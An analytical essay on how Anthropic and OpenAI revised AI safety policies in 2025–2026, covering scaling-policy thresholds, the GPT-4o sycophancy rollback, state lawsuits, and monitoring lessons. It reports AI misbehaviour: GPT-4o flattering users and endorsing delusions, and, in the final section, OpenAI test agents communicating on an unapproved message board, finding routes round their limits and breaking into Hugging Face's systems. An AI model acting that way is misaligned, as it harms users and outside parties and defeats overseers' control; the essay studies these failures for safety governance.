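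In March 2025, version 2.1 split the research threshold into one for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and another for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both changes refined existing categories. Anthropic said they were meant to clarify which abilities called for safeguards beyond ASL-3, the strictest standard it had defined in detail.

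Version 2.2 made a small change to the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. The standard had already excluded protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's filters, so a few employees capable of stealing the model made little difference. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement only eight days before it first applied the ASL-3 standard, to Claude Opus 4.

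### The rewrite of February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic described its central promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise with two lists. The first contains what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

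Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Difficulty with measurement also contributed to the rewrite. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its latest model had crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research work, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 says that the company can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. This is a reason to require a general argument for safety instead of a list of tests, but it doesn't explain why the requirement should depend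 on competitors.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it will delay until its own are at least as good. The policy contains no promise to delay when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. This situation is likely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

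No new hazard prompted this change. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so by the standard of open-minded updatelessness, it should have put any exception for competition in the original promise, and adding one later was a new choice. Anthropic's own argument is closer to carrying over the promise's purpose. Anthropic says that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that pausing while careless rivals continue might increase that risk.

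The disagreement is about what the promise was for. If it was meant to keep Anthropic's own models from imposing an unacceptable risk, the rewrite abandoned that purpose, but if it was meant to make the world safer, the rewrite may have served it. The hypothetical developer had the same trouble with its "cyberattack" row, whose meaning nobody had written down. Anthropic, however, left some evidence for the first reading. By its own account, the earlier policy applied whether or not other developers did the same.

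The rewrite also gave sabotage by AI models its own row. This was another refinement, because Anthropic had previously dealt with sabotage under the threshold for automating entry-level research work. The earlier threshold for weapons of mass destruction included radiological and nuclear weapons, but the new rows cover only chemical and biological ones.

### One threshold, several definitions

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. Most of the difficulty concerned the threshold for automated research, which version 3.0 had set at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress.

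The difference is large. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a company would have to achieve in one year to double the pace. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve less, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

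Version 3.4 also clarified whether the threshold is met when the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools but stays the same with them. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic decided that this would not count, because whatever was slowing progress might go on cancelling out the help from AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

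Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for novel weapons. In February, the threshold covered models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Since May, it has covered models that can replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, on a well-resourced team making weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The lower level of harm makes the threshold easier to reach, but requiring the model to replace a specialist probably makes it harder. An outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic tightened or loosened the threshold overall.

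| Version | Main change | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | More flexible tests; new research threshold; weaker consequences for self-copying | Measurement trouble; new judgements about known hazards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split of the research threshold; end of the plan to define levels in advance | Vague thresholds |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Exclusion of sophisticated insiders | New judgement about a known threat |
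| 3.0, February 2026 | Withdrawal of unilateral commitments | Competition; measurement trouble |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; explicit freedom to pause | Vague wording |
| 3.2, late April 2026 | More power for the Trust over outside reviews | Governance |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the novel weapons threshold | Poor fit with the threat |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Another definition of the research threshold; a smaller guaranteed readership for unredacted risk reports | Vague threshold; confidentiality |

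By Anthropic's own account, none of these eight revisions followed the discovery of a hazard nobody had considered, so the theory of awareness growth explains little of the policy's history. The company mostly had trouble defining the hazards it had already listed, and competition led to its largest change.

### Four rows and a duty to explain them

Version 3.4 was still the latest in early November, when Cotra (2026) discussed it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The table in version 3.4 lists four hazards.

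| Hazard | When a model crosses the threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing types of chemical or biological weapon | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams don't become much more dangerous |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It can replace scarce world-leading experts | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; warn policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
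| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | It has enough access and ability that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research and development | It can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI has plausibly helped double the pace of progress | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and outside review | A strong argument that even leading states and malicious insiders gain no significant help |

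The policy has no catch-all row for hazards it doesn't list. Anthropic must, however, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must state the criteria the company used to choose its threat models (the specific ways a model could cause harm). Outsiders can then ask whether a missing hazard failed those criteria or was never considered. Most companies' frameworks have no such requirement.

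The first *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the same four categories, which Anthropic calls "particularly salient". It has an appendix on the criteria and explains the choice of individual threats. Anthropic prioritized sabotage because it could do nearly as much harm as the company's other top risks, and because working on it early would provide useful experience. The report lists eight ways a model might commit sabotage and includes a section on "other pathways". This section is a small catch-all for sabotage, but it doesn't help with hazards outside the four categories.

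### Claude Mythos Preview and the missing row for hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking. The policy's thresholds cannot have required this, because version 3.0 had no threshold for people who use a model to attack computers, and Anthropic did not add one in version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April. Version 3.1 did clarify that the company could hold back a model even where the policy didn't require it.

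Cyberattack was a known hazard. OpenAI had tracked it since 2023, and most developers with a published framework listed it. Anthropic also knew of it but had not set a threshold for it. If anything was surprising, it was how soon a model became so capable, and evidence of that kind calls for ordinary updating.

Anthropic acted much as the hypothetical developer does when it carries over the purpose of its promise. The outcome was probably better than if Anthropic had followed only the letter of its policy, which allowed it to release the model to everyone. But outsiders could not have predicted the restriction from the policy, and they would have had no grounds under it to complain if Anthropic had decided against the restriction. The policy also did not set conditions for lifting the restriction.

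More surprisingly, Anthropic revised the policy three more times by July and still did not add a row. Anthropic limits the policy to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". In June, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models were now tools of national strategic consequence. It is hard to see why a hazard that large should have no threshold. Anthropic may have a good reason, for instance that defenders can use the same models to repair flaws before attackers find them. The criteria in its Risk Reports are the natural place to explain it.

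### Meeting the research threshold

The research threshold is the current table's first example of how an if-then commitment works after the rewrite. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to say that it had met this threshold. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company bases its conclusion on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

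The policy allows this because its condition is that Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace. Including expectations makes sense because faster progress shows up in test results only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for the results would act late. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

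Outsiders had reached similar conclusions a few days earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private data, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold.

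Under the 2023 approach, Anthropic would have had to stop if it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Now it would take the measures in its own plan, such as security research and fuller logs, and would pause only if the conditions about competitors hold. It is even unclear whether Anthropic must obtain an outside review. That duty applies when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the research threshold. Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of its rate of progress, but the day before the filing it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not. It therefore isn't obvious that any existing model counts as highly capable.

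### The November measures

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws to slow the most advanced AI development and announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights against theft. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

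As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into better models. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei recommends a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days at first.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July, one of which involved Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions. Anthropic was responding to evidence in that case, whereas it delayed training in November because it had decided to adopt a higher standard. No threshold in version 3.4 required the pause or the delay. Together with the restriction on Mythos Preview, these decisions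 suggest that the thresholds were a poor guide to when Anthropic would hold back in 2026.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay.

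If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait as AI research accelerated, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They note that researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress accelerates, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland stresses that the range of possible outcomes is wide.

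Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but a six-week delay in one stage of training can hurt a company commercially without delaying the danger by much. The commercial harm may not have been very large either, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or thought it made an expensive accident less likely. The extra time still has some value if Anthropic uses it to secure the model's weights, a benefit that the timing forecasts don't measure.

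### Broken promises

Critics of Anthropic make two complaints that are easy to confuse. One is that it is doing too little, which could be true of a company that had never promised anything. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician and philosopher of risk Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people have signed a statement about the severe risks of Anthropic's work, which its organisers released the day before the company's shares went on sale.

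The other complaint is that Anthropic broke its word, mainly in the February rewrite. The company had said it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it now commits to this only where competitors' behaviour allows. People relied on the earlier promise. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Some supporters of scaling policies also hoped that legislators would treat voluntary practice as a minimum for regulation. If legislators do, a weaker promise lowers the minimum for everyone.

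Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be "a living document". This is a good defence of changing a badly worded threshold, but a weaker one of withdrawing the promise that gave the thresholds their force, because a reader in 2023 would have expected the details to change and the promise to remain.

Amodei's broader defence is an argument he calls the Race to the Top. He argues that by adopting responsible practices and succeeding commercially, Anthropic attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy the practices to compete. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also objects that a company that stays in front to set an example encourages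 its rivals to speed up too, a tension Amodei acknowledges.

### Telling honest revision from convenient revision

A revision is more credible if the company makes it before knowing whether the old rule would have been a burden. Two of Anthropic's revisions are less credible because of their timing. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders came eight days before the standard first applied. The July change to the research threshold, which ruled out one way of crossing it, came a week before the date on which METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed it. In both cases the stated reason may still be the true one, since a company often notices a flaw in a rule when it is about to apply it.

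The direction of the changes offers only limited evidence of whether Anthropic was just learning from experience. A company that was only learning should find some of its rules too lax and others too strict. Anthropic tightened its policy by adding thresholds and giving the Trust more power over outside reviews, but it also weakened the rule on self-copying and withdrew its central promise. These changes differ too much in importance for a simple count to explain why they were made. Anthropic has set itself a better standard for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it.

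Anthropic's record on these goals is partly reassuring. One goal was to build an internal method for getting round its filters on chemical and biological weapons that matched everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. In February, Anthropic said it had only moderate confidence that it could do this. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal in October, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons filters. But the company set this goal itself and judged whether it had met it.

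A stronger test is whether a company acts as its stated reason predicts. If Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promises because of competition, it should support rules that bind every developer and accept stricter ones itself once its rivals must follow them. Amodei's proposals fit the first prediction, since he wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases. It is not yet known whether Anthropic would accept stricter rules. It has adopted a 14-day wait and recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. If the law imposed the longer wait and Anthropic then lobbied for exceptions, that would suggest competition was not its real reason.

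Anthropic's November delay is some evidence that the company will make sacrifices it has not promised to make. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the October prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down on its own, but a month later it did, slightly. The delay also shows that Anthropic could slow down unilaterally, which makes it harder to argue that it could not have kept any unconditional promise.

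Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But readers can't check whether Anthropic met the research threshold in November or months earlier, so they can't tell whether it delayed reporting the crossing until it suited the company.

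Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company could make the next revision easier to judge by recording now the purpose of each new promise and the circumstances that would release it from that promise. If Anthropic later cites a circumstance that it had considered but not listed as an exception, readers will know that it has made a new decision.

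## Flattery and emotional dependence in ChatGPT, 2025: a hazard noticed by users

Anthropic mostly revised its rules for hazards it had already listed, but in April 2025 ChatGPT's users noticed a hazard that OpenAI's release tests did not cover. An update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, had made it sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It praised almost any idea, and users reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans (VentureBeat, 2025).

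OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The company published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), a programmer who had criticised the first as thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

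### Four checks and a missing one

OpenAI adjusts a chat model by having it write answers, scoring them, and making the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and used fresher data.

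Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
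| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Hands-on use by experts | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy test | Did not exist | |

OpenAI also uses red-teaming, the check most likely to find an unfamiliar risk, but only for frontier models and risky new products. A personality change to a year-old model would not clearly qualify.

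OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed the testers' vague unease against good test results and positive user feedback. It launched the model because of that feedback, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weaker evidence for launching than it seemed, because people may well like a flattering model more than an honest one. Suppose the launch form had included a line for sycophancy, and staff had initially put the probability that the update was seriously sycophantic at 0.05. Suppose also that testers are four times as likely to feel uneasy about a sycophantic model as about a sound one, and that users are 1.5 times as likely to approve of it. If the two signals are independent,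 the testers' unease raises the probability to 0.17, and the users' approval raises it further, to 0.24. Because the actual form had no such line, the unease was not tied to any specific hazard, and the approval counted only in favour of launching.

### Letting a tester's unease stop a launch

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

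The rule about impressions is a modest catch-all, because testers' unease can count against a launch even if they haven't named a hazard or estimated its likelihood. That makes it more useful than OpenAI's old "unknown unknowns" row, which could not block a launch. But OpenAI didn't specify how many testers have to object, or how strongly, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company had broken the rule.

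### From flattery to dependence

Users complained about the flattery because it was obvious. They are less likely to complain about dependence, since a person who relies on a chatbot for company may be satisfied with it. OpenAI wrote in May that one of its biggest lessons was that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of serious distress or dependence in a given week. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, using the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April. The last column shows how often the model responded as OpenAI wanted in deliberately difficult test conversations, before and after an update on 3 October.

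| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per 500 million | Desired responses, August and October models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 27%, 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 77%, 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 50%, 97% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together. They include people who show signs of a problem, many of whom would have had it without ChatGPT, so they don't measure how many people the chatbot made worse.

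Detection is difficult too, because OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to avoid missing real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points in the first row. The more than 170 clinicians who helped with the work also disagreed at times about what a good response was, and when they rated the same responses, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

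OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a results table with a row for each, alongside eleven old rows. Each row has its own score, so the additions did not require changing the others.

OpenAI launched the August model without these two tests and ran them afterwards. The model did much worse on them than on the established self-harm tests. Low first scores were unsurprising because OpenAI had built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so they don't necessarily show that models do worst on hazards nobody tests for. The delay is easier to criticise, because OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance in April and took another six months to make the subject part of its standard tests.

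### The states take up sycophancy

State attorneys general (2025), who enforce consumer protection law in the United States, soon raised the same hazard in a letter to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and ten others. They asked the companies to test models for sycophancy before release and to have procedures for recalling a model if its developer can't stop dangerous outputs. They also asked them to keep safety decisions separate from efforts to raise revenue, and to notify users who had been exposed to harmful flattery.

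The attorneys general defined sycophancy partly in OpenAI's words, and cited the company's May account as an admission that the behaviour can raise safety concerns. A company that explains a failure frankly gives its opponents evidence, so other companies may decide to publish less. That would be a loss, because outsiders know which test was missing mainly because of OpenAI's account.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a design feature and cites a four-week MIT study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it. Lonely people may also choose to chat more, so this comparison doesn't show which came first. Later that month, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, asking about sycophancy among other things, according to Harvey's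 *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states present the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They rely mainly on consumer protection law, so the cases may depend on whether judges and juries believe OpenAI told the truth about its product, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

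In November, Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion. In OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit. California had sued a day earlier over safeguards in AI development.

In response to the October suits, OpenAI said that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and all of the October allegations may concern events before that release, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Oregon's lawyers allege that the new safeguards are easy to bypass and that the teen version did not alert parents when a young user asked about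 suicide or eating disorders.

Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that the people who came to harm were in crisis before they used ChatGPT. The October 2025 figures can't show whether that is true, because they count signs of distress without identifying the cause.

The April update is poor evidence of deliberate manipulation, since OpenAI withdrew it within days even though trial users had liked it. It is better evidence of carelessness. It is also of little use in judging the milder agreeableness of the models OpenAI kept in service, which most of the lawsuits would have to be about.

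### Who was unaware?

The states say the harms were foreseeable, and many people had foreseen at least those from sycophancy. The attorneys general cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) as evidence that training on human feedback encourages models to match users' beliefs at the expense of the truth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec had a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk, and some were researching emotional reliance.

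All these people were aware of the hazard, but the organisation was not aware of it in the sense that matters for a release. A reasonable equivalent of Steele and Stefánsson's standard for awareness is that a company is aware of a hazard if its release procedure would prompt staff to consider it even if none of them remembered it. By this standard, a company can become aware of a hazard by adding a test, even if no employee learns anything new, and can lose that awareness by deleting the test.

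When nobody has thought of a hazard, a company has to search for it. It can run open-ended tests, read users' complaints closely, and keep the means to withdraw a model quickly, but it may still find the hazard too late.

When specialists already know about a hazard, a more routine and much more reliable remedy is to list the known problems covered by the company's own rules, its research projects and the published literature, and check which release test would catch each one. In April 2025, this check would have shown that OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no release test for it.

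If a company made some effort to look for new hazards, it can fairly say that it could not have tested for one nobody had described. That excuse does not apply to a hazard described in the company's own rules, whatever the courts decide about legal responsibility.

OpenAI seems not to have expected changes that looked harmless separately to produce sycophancy together. It was also late to notice the growth in personal use. Sycophancy is more dangerous there, because encouraging someone to act on a delusion can do more harm than approving bad code. A company therefore needs to reconsider how severe a familiar hazard is when people start to use its product differently.

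### Harm without an event

A developer could have followed its frontier safety framework perfectly and still released the April update. The update changed how GPT-4o behaved without giving it any obvious new ability, so it would not have crossed a capability threshold. Most of OpenAI's launch-blocking tests were designed to catch harm by malicious users, but this update put the users themselves at risk. The persuasion category that OpenAI had just dropped would probably not have helped either, because the company had planned to test for persuasion with political articles and phishing emails.

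A trial can miss a rare harm that would injure thousands of people at full scale. Suppose an update gravely injures one user in 100,000. Among 500 million users, that is 5,000 people, enough to meet the Preparedness Framework's standard for the size of a severe harm. In a trial with 500,000 users, it is only five. At the rate OpenAI estimated in October, about 750 users in that trial would show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 27, so five more cases would be too few to notice.

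After release, the harm would still appear as separate cases that someone would have to think to connect, rather than as a single event to investigate. Emotional dependence that develops slowly might also fail to meet OpenAI's requirement that a tracked harm be either sudden or impossible to remedy.

Tests are usually too short to catch emotional dependence. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only over time, from subtle signals spread across many messages, and it has developed tests that simulate extended conversations. These should help detect a conversation that gradually goes wrong, but they are less likely to detect a person seeing less of their friends over several months.

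There is still a good argument for keeping frontier safety frameworks narrow. A rule that can halt development needs a trigger that people can recognise, and OpenAI warns that its estimates of distress may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods. If a pause depended on the 0.07% figure, the company could start or end it by changing a definition. Reviewers who also had to judge every change of tone would have less time for biological weapons, and might get used to waiving pauses. And while nobody can recall a pathogen, a developer can often correct a slow harm after noticing it. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day.

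This argument works only if another procedure that can also stop a launch covers what the framework leaves out. OpenAI had no such procedure for sycophancy in April 2025. Learning from mistakes is also a poor policy when the harm includes deaths, because restoring an old model does not help the people its replacement has already harmed.

A company can keep its catastrophe framework narrow and set limits on gradual harms elsewhere. For example, it could hold back any update that handles difficult conversations about delusions or dependence worse than the current model does. OpenAI has had tests suitable for such a rule since October 2025. The rule would depend less on exactly how emotional reliance is defined than a limit on the number of dependent users would, because it compares two models on the same test.

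## OpenAI's test agents break into outside systems, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability communicated with one another without approval and broke into other companies' systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity. OpenAI had left out some of its products' safeguards so that it could measure the models' full capabilities.

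### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and some forbidden internet access | Reports no action |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
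| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and responders found signs of unauthorised control over it | Repaired the known weaknesses and restarted hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible | Stopped the test, told Hugging Face, then told the public |

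The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, after the tests had restarted. OpenAI learned of its part in it only a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI says in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter account published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says they "should have". "Should have" seems right for 27 June, when responders already knew that agents in a test had set up their own way to communicate.

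### A flaw in the software or a problem with the agents

On 5 July, OpenAI's responders closed the software flaw, cancelled the credentials that agents had used, told the software's maker and let work continue, as a good security team would. This is enough if the flaw is the whole problem. But if agents tend to look for a way round their limits whenever they get stuck, they will look for another flaw. On 8 July, a day after the tests restarted, agents reached the internet by a different route.

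OpenAI had classified a new kind of event as a security incident, which determined who dealt with it and what they tried to fix. A security team responds to an incident by repairing a system. If OpenAI had called the event a loss of control, the people who train the model would have had to explain its behaviour, and they might have stopped running it until they could. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication.

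Treating each warning separately also made it harder to weigh them together. Suppose the staff had kept a row for the possibility that the agents themselves were the problem, with a credence of 0.02, and that each warning was five times as likely if this was true as if it was false. If the warnings are independent, the May warning raises the credence to 0.09, the June warning to 0.34 and the early July warning to 0.72. These invented numbers illustrate how three warnings can justify stopping a test when one would not. Without the row, staff can find a separate, less worrying explanation for each warning.

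The wrong heading can't be the whole explanation. On 27 June, the on-call staff saw no need to stop, even though the responders had linked the message board to the suspicious activity. They had some excuse, because a hacking test normally produces suspicious activity, and they seem to have had no clear rule to follow. Without clear rules, a new row in a register would have achieved little. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

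Outsiders can't check much of this account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July. The decision not to stop the test in June and the decision to restart testing after the July repairs fall outside or at the edge of that period. Redwood Research also says that confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report was outside the scope of the investigation.

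### What OpenAI stopped, and why

After recognising what had happened, OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models responsible. Six days later, they found another version from the same family still in use, which suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of what was running.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Immediately after the incident, it had suspended research in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed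 each workload before resuming it, and gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments.

Stopping everything that shared the dangerous features was sensible, because a company can't undo a break-in. OpenAI says the changes caused great cost and delays, but it could restart the work, including delayed training runs, piece by piece as it learned more.

OpenAI also changed what happens when staff are unsure. For the most serious alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the 27 June test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. Like OpenAI's earlier rule about testers' unease, this one is a modest catch-all.

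The rule still depends on monitors to raise the alert, and they check for behaviour OpenAI can already describe, such as unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect other unexpected behaviour.

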